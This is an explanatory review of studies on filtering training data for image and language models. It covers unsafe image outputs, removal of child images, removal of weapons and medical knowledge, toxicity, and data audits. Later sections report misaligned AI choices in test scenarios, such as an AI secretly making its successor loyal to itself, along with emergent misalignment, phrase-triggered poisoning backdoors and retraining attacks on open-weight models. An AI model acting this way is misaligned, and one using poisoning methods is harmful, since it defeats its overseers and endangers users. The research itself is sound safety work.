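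The rate of unsafe outputs rose to 23.1% when the researchers trained on 1.5 million real pictures from MONET, the open dataset by Aubin and colleagues, so the unsafe outputs were not a quirk of training on synthetic pictures. The size of the set does not explain the increase, because a synthetic set half as large gave 15.3%. Real pictures differ from synthetic ones in subject and style, and it is unclear which difference matters. The whole series from 0% to 9.6% used synthetic pictures, so applying the results to models trained on web data takes some caution.

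Filtering the pictures also does not change the text encoder, which learned from other data and stayed fixed during training. Replacing ordinary CLIP with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to remove unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 14.7% to 9.6%. The researchers also found and removed a single direction in the T5-Gemma embeddings that separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones. This did not help (16.8%, compared with 15.6% before), so the problem does not lie in one removable feature of the encoder.

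The remaining possibility is that the model combines things it learned separately. Its training data may have included harmless pictures of kitchen knives, people lying down and spilled red paint, and a user can ask for all three in one prompt. A filter that checks pictures one at a time should keep all of these images.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such recombination under controlled conditions in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained small image generators on simple shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. In the basic setting, the training data contained only four of them, a large red circle and three shapes that each differed from it in one property. The model learned to draw the other four too, including the small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at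 least two properties.

Combinations further from the training data took longer to learn, and the ability to produce them appeared rather suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by noting that if the model gets each of three properties right with probability $a$, it gets all three right with probability $a^3$. A modest improvement on each property can therefore greatly improve the combined result. Raising $a$ from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, raises the chance of getting all three right from 22% to 73%. Rare properties also took much longer to combine.

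Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models, and the shapes they studied are far simpler than scenes of violence. They note that Stable Diffusion could draw lizards in unusual colours but struggled with pandas. Recombination is therefore possible in principle but hard to predict for a given pair of concepts.

*No Safe Dose* reaches its explanation by elimination. It does not trace any unsafe output back to harmless training pictures, and mistakes by the judge, LlavaGuard, are another possible explanation. A quarter of the way through training, when the 0% model had only recently stopped producing pure noise, LlavaGuard judged a third of its pictures unsafe. This suggests LlavaGuard sometimes flags pictures because they are malformed. Having people check a sample of the flagged outputs would show how much of the 16.6% is actually unsafe.

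Differences between categories fit the idea of recombination. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the outputs followed the unsafe share of the training data most consistently, presumably because a model has to see examples to draw them. Hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Whether a picture humiliates someone depends on how its parts relate, and the parts can be ordinary. Categories with more training examples did not always add more to the outputs. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original data but added only 0.8 points to the outputs, while nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8. A developer with limited resources should therefore not start with the largest category by default.

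### Ordinary prompts

The 1,000 ordinary prompts in the test led to a very different result.

| Unsafe share of training set | Unsafe outputs, ordinary prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe, whatever the training set contained. That is only 5 to 12 unsafe pictures per model, so the test could have missed a small effect, but it rules out a rise close to the ten percentage points seen with adversarial prompts. Someone who tested a model with everyday requests would not notice that a tenth of its training pictures were unsafe.

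The overall figures of 16.6% to 26.4% thus depend on the mix of prompts. If only one request in 100 were adversarial, the difference between the cleanest and most contaminated training sets would be about 0.1 percentage points. That may still matter to a service with millions of users. The adversarial prompts are also plausible, since many come from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and pictures made with them.

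Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts. This figure compares the 0% set with a 5% set they created by adding copies. Filtering the original 1.2% set lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth.

### Further training and picture quality

Developers usually train an image generator further before release, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with all seven models, using about 3,100 pictures that all four judges considered safe. Every model became less safe. The 0% model went from 16.6% to 25.3% and the 1.2% model from 20.6% to 26.6%, so the benefit of filtering the original dataset shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

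The researchers suspect that the extra training made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, including the unsafe ones. Among 17 openly available image generators released between 2022 and 2026, newer models also tended to produce more unsafe pictures. That trend is weaker evidence because the developers also changed many other things.

Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. FID, a common measure of quality, compares generated pictures as a group with real ones, and lower scores are better. The 0% model scored 28.1 and the 1.2% model scored 27.9. But the filter had removed only 1.2% of the data.

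Removing much more data can make a model worse at following unrelated prompts, as Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Pristine Models*. They chose 11 concepts to restrict in CC12M, a collection of web images. These included weapons, well-known fictional characters and children, along with some harmless concepts as a test. A vision-language model labelled about 38% of the data as showing at least one of them. Training an image model without these pictures lowered the rate at which it produced restricted concepts when asked from 56.4% to 5.9%. However, its score for following prompts unrelated to those concepts also fell, from 84.2 to 79.3.

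The removed pictures had also contained useful examples of lighting, composition and how objects touch each other. Sundara Rajan and colleagues instead trained a model on all the pictures, but confined what it learned about restricted concepts to a part they could detach afterwards. This recovered some of the quality, with a score of 82.3, but the model produced restricted concepts 13.3% of the time.

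Filtering was also far more effective in this experiment than in *No Safe Dose*. One likely reason is that a particular cartoon character is harder to put together from pictures of other things than a violent scene is.

### Removing pictures of children

Recombination is particularly worrying for CSAM. A model that has learned about children and adult sexual content from separate pictures might combine the two, even if its training data contained no CSAM. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow this advice. Creţu and colleagues examined how well this filtering works.

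They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, including word lists, language models that read the caption, programs that estimate age from faces, and vision-language models. The main test used 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people, with captions, from the web collection CC3M. About 17% showed someone under 18.

| Best detector of its type | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
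|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

Searching the captions for the words "child" and "children" found only 10.6% of the pictures that showed children. Adding captions to the picture detector raised recall by six percentage points but tripled the false-positive rate. On a second test set, drawn from the web collection LAION-Face, the best recall was 92.4%.

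Creţu and colleagues then filtered both collections with the detector that had done best on CC3M. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M (roughly 0.6% of what was left) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (roughly 2%), where the detector's recall was only 87.3%. The filter also removed 27% of CC3M, although only about 7% of its pictures showed children, so around three quarters of the removed pictures showed none.

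The researchers could not test whether the filtered models produce CSAM, for ethical and legal reasons, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines a child with something the model can learn from pictures of adults. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

They measure difficulty by the number of attempts someone needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, this is the smallest $n$ for which

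$$1-(1-r)^n\ge 0.95.$$

After filtering, people were much less sure that the pictures showed a child with glasses. But at most 12 attempts were enough to produce such a picture with the model trained on CC3M, and 9 with the one trained on LAION-Face, only a few more than without the filter. At least a fifth of attempts still succeeded.

The filter had more effect on how old the children looked than on whether the model produced pictures of them. In the pictures counted as successes, the child looked about 15 years old on average, compared with 7 or 8 without the filter. The detectors may have missed teenagers more often than small children, or the model may have relied on what it learned from the remaining images of adults.

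If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. After Creţu and colleagues did this, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Better detection would not have solved this. They imitated a perfect filter by testing an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character, but after further training about 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open ones.

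The researchers acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this applies to CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and a combination that changes more of the picture may be harder for a model to generate. The researchers also trained their filtered and unfiltered models on far smaller datasets than commercial developers use, because training on billions of pictures would have cost too much.

### Damage to related concepts

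Pictures of children also show other things, such as playgrounds and mothers. Creţu and colleagues prompted models trained with and without filtering to generate images of three such concepts, 50 times each.

The model trained on filtered LAION-Face data was worse at drawing "playground", while the model trained on filtered CC3M data was not. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playground pictures. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so the model still had plenty of pictures of empty playgrounds to learn from.

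"Woman" did not become harder to generate, and "mother" became easier in some cases, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers are simpler. But mothers looked older with both datasets, and with LAION-Face, women and mothers more often appeared as paintings or other stylised images instead of photographs.

A filter with fewer false positives removed some of these effects on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. So false positives cause only some of the damage. Larger datasets would probably contain enough playgrounds even after filtering, but their selection of mothers could still be skewed.

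A standard measure of overall picture quality changed significantly in only two comparisons. Such measures average over many subjects, so a model can lose the ability to draw playgrounds without a noticeable drop in the score. The same applies to the FID scores in *No Safe Dose*. They show that filtering did not make pictures worse in general, but they could easily fail to reflect damage to medical pictures or classical sculpture.

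### Two expectations of filtering

Friedrich and colleagues call filtering cheap and effective but insufficient alone, while Creţu and colleagues see little protection in it. They disagree largely because they measure different things. *No Safe Dose* reports the average share of unsafe pictures over a fixed list of prompts, whereas Creţu and colleagues ask how long a determined person has to keep trying to get one.

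The same result can look quite different on the two scales. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering the original dataset lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 22.8% to 18.3% on adversarial prompts. A company that receives a million such prompts would have 45,000 fewer unsafe pictures to catch. But filtering would hardly stop someone who picks prompts at random from that list, because they would need only 15 attempts instead of 12 for a 95% chance of an unsafe picture.

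The filters also had different tasks. Friedrich and colleagues removed the unsafe pictures but left the harmless parts of the combination in the data. Creţu and colleagues removed one of those parts, which should prevent the model from producing the combination if the filter finds every example. OpenAI removed a broader part when it trained a version of its image generator GLIDE without any pictures of people. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers could not get it to draw a person. Removing a necessary part can therefore stop users from prompting the model to produce the combination, but removing a broader part makes the model less useful. Removing only children would limit the model less than removing all people, but current detectors miss too many pictures of children.

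Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well on larger datasets, partly because a filter with the same recall leaves more pictures of children behind. *No Safe Dose* suggests that the share of such pictures matters rather than their number, in which case the larger number would not be a problem in itself. The comparison by Creţu and colleagues cannot settle this, because the LAION-Face model, which needed fewer attempts than the CC3M model, was trained on data with both more remaining pictures of children and a larger share of them. No one has yet repeated the matched comparisons of *No Safe Dose* with a filter that removes only one part of a combination.

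The sharpest disagreement is about models with open weights. Friedrich and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the more durable safeguards for these models, because users can switch off a filter that checks prompts or finished pictures. This holds for someone who uses the model as it is, but the results of Creţu and colleagues are the better guide when someone is willing to train it further. In *No Safe Dose* itself, a round of training on harmless pictures undid most of the benefit of filtering.

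## What language models learn from filtered text

Developers filter text for three purposes. They may want to keep a model from learning something, such as how to make a virus more contagious, or from adopting a tone, such as that of an abusive internet forum. They may also want to discourage conduct, such as deceiving users, by removing examples of it. Filtering has worked best for limiting knowledge. For tone and conduct, what developers add to the data can matter more than what they remove.

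### Removing knowledge

Three teams trained language models from scratch with and without text on a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology related to bioweapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, removed text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

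| | Bioweapons-related biology | Weapons of mass destruction | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 6.9 billion | "medium", number not given | 61 million to 1.8 billion |
| Filter | word list, partly followed by a classifier | one classifier | classifier that scores every token |
| Share removed | 8.4% of documents in the main training phase | not given | 3% to 50% of tokens, depending on the threshold |
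| Target knowledge | at chance on the stricter of two tests | from 33.7% to 30.8% correct, with chance at 25% | near chance on two medical exams |
| General performance | no apparent loss | no significant loss | slight loss in biology |
| Retraining | resisted 10,000 training steps | not tested | took up to 13 times as much text as after unlearning |

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* begins with a word list. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject, and any web page with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data without further checks. About 92% of documents passed this way. The developer can then either delete the rest or have a classifier check them first. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computation for training.

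O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters in the last phase of training, which contains more scientific text. A word list alone removed 9.4% of the documents. Adding a classifier as a second stage lowered this to 5.0%, since the classifier labeled almost half of the flagged documents harmless. In the main phase they used the word list alone, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

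Checking what a model doesn't know is difficult. The usual test is WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a stricter test, in which they rated each answer separately without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice test they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but some knowledge or some shortcut remained.

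The result from Anthropic is smaller. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. Its accuracy is then

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}.$$

An accuracy of 33.7% corresponds to knowing 11.6% of the answers and guessing the rest, and 30.8% to knowing 7.7%. The filter removed a third of the model's knowledge, which was limited to begin with. Shortcuts also help on these questions, so part of either figure may not reflect knowledge.

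Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier can make a worse filter. They had no labelled web pages, so they compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Claude over all the training data would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second stage after the small model. The small model worked as a filter on its own, but a model trained on data filtered in both stages did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents were too different from real web pages. The same problem made LAION's NSFW classifier look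 better in its own test than on Stable Diffusion's pictures.

### Retraining and information in the prompt

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training their models on the 24,453 documents twice. This took 305 million tokens, about 10,000 steps, and 17 hours on two graphics processors. At the end, the filtered models still substantially resisted learning the subject. The best safeguards that developers apply to finished models failed more than ten times sooner.

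One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. It stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking probably blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights, and almost any further training can restore that access. The filtered models had never acquired most of that knowledge, and they did not gain it from the further training.

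This seems to be the opposite of what Creţu and colleagues found for images, where a little further training undid the filter, but the tasks were very different. Their attacker had to teach the model one cartoon character or what a child looks like, while an attacker teaching a branch of biology needs documents that contain thousands of separate facts.

An attacker's main expense is probably the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can also run a few thousand more, but the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous documents might be even harder to collect. Nobody has measured how high the quality of an attacker's documents would need to be.

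The size of filtering's advantage over other safeguards also depends on the test. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, a well-known "unlearning" method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one, while models trained with two forms of token filtering needed 3 and 13 times as much. The 1.5-fold advantage is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because the models were smaller, the rival method was different and the test required full recovery.

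Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. So a filtered chatbot with a search tool could use whatever the tool finds, although the user could have found it too. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts, but further training combined with abstracts in the prompt defeated every safeguard the researchers tried.

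The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could serve everyone with one model but give only vetted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers. The weakness is a serious gap for open models. O'Brien himself has warned that filtering alone is insufficient for them and that companies may be treating it as a complete solution.

### Documents and tokens

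Most filters keep or remove whole documents, even when only one sentence is unwanted. For example, Rathi and Radford reproduce a web page about growing vegetables without soil, which mentions in passing that *E. coli* and salmonella cause foodborne illness. A document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the useful gardening text with it.

The table is based on a hypothetical pool of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, and assumes filters that make no mistakes. Twenty documents are entirely medical, and another 200 each contain a 50-token medical passage.

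| What the filter removes | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely medical documents | 20,000 of 30,000 | 0 |
| Every document with a medical passage | 30,000 of 30,000 | 190,000 |
| Medical tokens | 30,000 of 30,000 | 0 |

The passages matter because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

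Token filtering leaves flagged tokens out of the training penalty, so the total penalty for a document is

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 if the classifier flagged token $x_t$ and 1 otherwise. The model gets no practice at predicting "salmonella", but the word still stands in the text when it predicts what comes next. Rathi and Radford call this loss masking. In a stricter version, which they call removal, they also replace each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the word. The sentence then has a hole in it, which makes the surrounding text less coherent.

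They compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods did the same damage to the models' medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to their knowledge of biology. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left a model able to predict medical text only as well as one trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. By this measure, both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

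The difference between token and document filtering was much less visible on medical exams, because both brought scores on two of the exams close to chance, where they could hardly fall further. The difference was clearer in free-form answers to common health questions. Models with token filtering answered these correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect.

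Whether a token is medical depends on its context. "Virus" may appear in a text on influenza or computer security, so a classifier has to read the words on both sides. To get training labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to process the training data, though it still disagreed with about 11% of the labels.

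To find out how much such errors matter, the two researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. If a classifier is right with probability $a$ and a share $r$ of its decisions are flipped, the error rate becomes

$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a).$$

For a classifier with accuracy $a=0.89$, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but once the rate was high, further errors changed little. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, since a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But every model trained this way also got somewhat worse at everything else.

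Random flips probably do less damage to filtering than real classifier errors. They leave scattered words from every part of medicine, whereas a classifier that doesn't recognise, say, dentistry leaves all of dentistry in place.

One practical advantage of token classifiers was that they still worked well when trained on rough labels. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole documents and gave every token its document's label, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on a tiny one's labels also outperformed the tiny one, while document classifiers trained this way showed no such improvement.

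It is unclear whether filtering keeps getting more effective beyond the model sizes tested. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filters miss. Their largest model and the one in *Deep Ignorance* are both small by commercial standards, so the trend can't rule this out.

### Removing a tone

Researchers usually call text toxic if it is insulting, hateful or likely to drive people out of a conversation, and they measure this with an automated score. Removing toxic text from training data makes a model's output less toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered C4 with a toxicity classifier, and stricter filters tended to produce less toxic models.

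In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to measuring a model's toxicity right after *pretraining*, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Developers nearly always adjust a model after this phase, so the paper focuses on how toxic the model is after adjustment. It argues that a model with a clear concept of toxicity is easier to adjust.

Researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Adding more 4chan text made the models more toxic when used without modification, but it also made them better at recognising toxic statements.

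The proposed mechanism has to do with limited space. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction among its internal numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\ne i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert,$$

its overlap with the concept closest to it. A value of 0 means that one can change this concept without touching any other. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincided with the one for slang, pushing a model away from insults would also push it away from slang.

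In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. It became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. For the real models, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from one component whether a text is toxic. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than without it. But the number of components with very accurate probes also rose, and those components are the ones that matter for the next step.

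That step, called steering, shifts the activity of 30 selected components away from the direction of toxicity while the model writes. As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, the toxicity of steered models first fell, then climbed again at higher shares. The least toxic model after steering was trained on a moderate amount of abusive text, and this approach reduced general ability less than other ways of detoxifying did.

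*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* counts 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic, so even the model trained without 4chan text had seen many toxic examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model needs toxic examples which a normal filter would have removed completely. And because the amount of C4 stayed the same, models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, in a more conversational style, which may explain some of the benefit.

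Recognising toxicity did not lead the models to avoid it, and without steering, the models that recognised it best also produced the most. The benefit appeared only when someone used the clearer concept of toxicity to steer the model. A developer who published the model without steering it would therefore be publishing a more toxic one.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested a gentler way of showing a model harmful material, using methods from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrites harmful web pages to explain why the content is harmful, and turns the worst ones into a request followed by a polite refusal. In some versions, a special tag also marks harmful text.

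Researchers trained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. They added treated material to the safe text from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any further adjustment, measured by how often it continued a harmful text when given the beginning. With ordinary text generation, adding the treated material after 20% or 60% of training was safest.

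The best time to introduce the treated material depended on how the model generated text. The tag makes it possible to generate several continuations at once and drop those after which the model predicts the tag. With this method, models trained on the treated material from the start did best. With ordinary generation, introducing it 20% of the way through training gave the safest results after a further round of harmless training on maths problems. General ability hardly differed, with average test scores between 35.6% and 37.2%.

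These results are evidence against training on safe text alone, but they don't show that raw abusive text is useful. The better models were trained on text about harmful subjects with explanations, refusals or tags attached. Unlike the safe-only model, they had also been trained to refuse by this stage, so their advantage may come from the refusals. Starting earlier also meant training on more of the treated text in total, but Sam and colleagues note that more of it did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing plays some part.

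Rathi and Radford offer a partial counterexample. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary ones. So a model can learn to decline a subject that it barely knows. (The model with document filtering learned this badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.)

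Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filter can make it unfamiliar. Insults use common words, so the model must recognise how those words are used. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation because both were unfamiliar.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, and tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. They suggest that training on bad examples helps only with tendencies. The experiments so far fit this suggestion, but they used different models, filters and tests, and no team has applied the same filter design to both knowledge and tendencies. For a developer who plans to adjust a model anyway, rewriting toxic pages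 currently looks safer than deleting them all or leaving them unchanged.

### Removing examples of conduct

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on them and then told "You are an AI assistant" might behave like those systems. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out documents that describe or encourage such behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared filtering with adding examples of good AI behaviour.

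They used models of the same size as in *Deep Ignorance* and built their baseline from that project's unfiltered model. They trained one model on data without most of the text about AI. To find this text, they used a word list, which flagged 9.3% of the main training data, including general discussions of AI and stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

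The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning against the wishes of the people in charge. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to the model. The added documents dealt with situations from the questions drawn from articles, but not from those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
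|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. The textbook column shows that the model had not simply memorised answers to the situations in its documents. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so they may be similar in style.

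A model that chose at random would make misaligned choices 50% of the time. The unfiltered model, at 45%, had almost no preference, and adding bad examples moved its rate from just below 50% to above it. This is weak evidence that stories about evil machines make models misbehave. The low rates after adding good examples are much harder to explain by chance.

The comparison also does not fully separate the effect of removing bad conduct from the effect of adding good conduct. The filter removed a lot of neutral and favourable writing about AI. The good examples often describe an AI system that considers the harmful option, explains why it is tempting and rejects it. So they also describe bad conduct, with a judgement attached, much like the rewritten web pages in *Safety Pretraining*. Using the filter and the good examples together gave about the same result as using the good examples alone.

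The effect persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The chatbot based on the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. The chatbot trained on additional bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, a result similar to that for the steered models with 4chan text. Good examples also worked when Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of pretraining, so a developer could try this without restarting pretraining.

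Average scores on seven general tests fell slightly, from 49% to 45% with good examples throughout training and to 47% with good examples only near the end. Removing text about AI lowered the average by one point.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing correctly between two options is very different from behaving well over hours of independent work. In a separate experiment, good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers still see a use for filtering out texts that would give a model practical knowledge for misconduct, such as a detailed account of how developers monitor its reasoning.

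### Documents that look harmless

All these filters select documents by their visible content. Research published in 2025 on *subliminal learning* showed that such filtering can fail completely. A model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, generates data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists can acquire the trait, even if the researchers first remove anything that seems to refer to it.

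The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model or a very similar one, so it is unlikely with text from unrelated models, such as the documents that Tice and colleagues added. But developers often use one version of a model to write training data for the next. Recording which model wrote a document can protect them better than reading it.

Deliberate poisoning is a different problem, in which an attacker publishes web pages that teach a model a hidden response, such as producing nonsense whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Other research from 2025 found that the number of pages needed stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of unsafe pictures in the training data seemed to matter more than the number. One plausible reason for the difference is that the attacker's phrase occurs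 nowhere else, so additional ordinary text doesn't dilute its meaning.

If an attack needs $n$ pages to reach the model and the filter has a recall of $r$ for such pages, the attacker has to plant

$$N=\frac{n}{1-r}.$$

If $n=200$ poisoned pages must get past a filter with a recall of 90%, the attacker has to plant 2,000 pages, or 0.0002% of a pool of a billion, which is probably feasible. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would delete a million harmless pages to catch 1,800 poisoned ones. In a larger pool, it would delete even more harmless pages, even if the number of poisoned pages stayed the same.

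### Whether large models need filters at all

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that quality filters will eventually become unnecessary. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as further training helped.

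The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on data from four of the five filters than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample. Even adding pages whose words had been shuffled eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear on the same page.

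Much of this is due to the amount of text left after filtering. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, so a model that trains for long has to repeat them many times. As computing power grows faster than the supply of text, developers with large budgets will increasingly have to repeat their data too.

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take for training on all of a large Common Crawl collection to work better than training on a filtered version. They compared the two on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extended the trend to 240 trillion. Their estimate was about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times what they estimate the largest training runs so far have used. The trend fits their data closely, but 240 trillion tokens is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample, and they expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.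 If they are right, developers could one day drop quality filters and the preference those filters give to some people's writing over others'.

These findings don't make content filters unnecessary, because the two kinds of filter have opposite goals. Mohri and colleagues measure how well a model predicts ordinary and educational text, so they count any additional knowledge as a gain. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is meant to keep the model from learning something. Mohri and colleagues also did not adjust their models after pretraining, so we can infer little from their results about tone or conduct. The argument about quantity is weaker for a filter that removes 5% or 9% of the documents than for one that removes 98%.

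Developers have a reason to make content filters more precise, because the harmless half of what a word list deletes would be of some use to a large model. Recall also matters more, because a model that can learn about Paris from pages of scrambled words can probably learn a good deal from the dangerous pages that a filter misses.

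## How the search method decides what a dataset audit finds

An auditor can examine only a small part of a dataset with billions of items, and how the auditor chooses that part limits what the audit can establish. A targeted search can prove that a dataset contains something, but to estimate how much, the auditor also has to examine a sample of the items the search left out. The best-known audits of LAION's datasets relied mainly on targeted searches, and readers can easily mistake their results for estimates of quantity.

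### Ranked results and prevalence

When LAION released LAION-400M in 2021, it announced that less than 1% of the dataset's 414 million pictures were NSFW, and it put a search page online. That September, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into the page (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021). Many of the words, including "nun", "aunty", "Latina" and "desi" (a word for South Asian people and things), returned pornography, and some results showed rape.

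These findings don't contradict the announcement. One percent of 414 million is more than 4 million pictures, and a search page displays only the pictures closest to the query. Suppose 500 explicit pictures are closer to "aunty" than any harmless picture is. The first 500 results will then be explicit, whether the dataset contains 500 explicit pictures in total or 4 million. A page of results shows that the dataset contains explicit pictures and that people can come across them without looking for them, but it can't show what percentage of the dataset is explicit.

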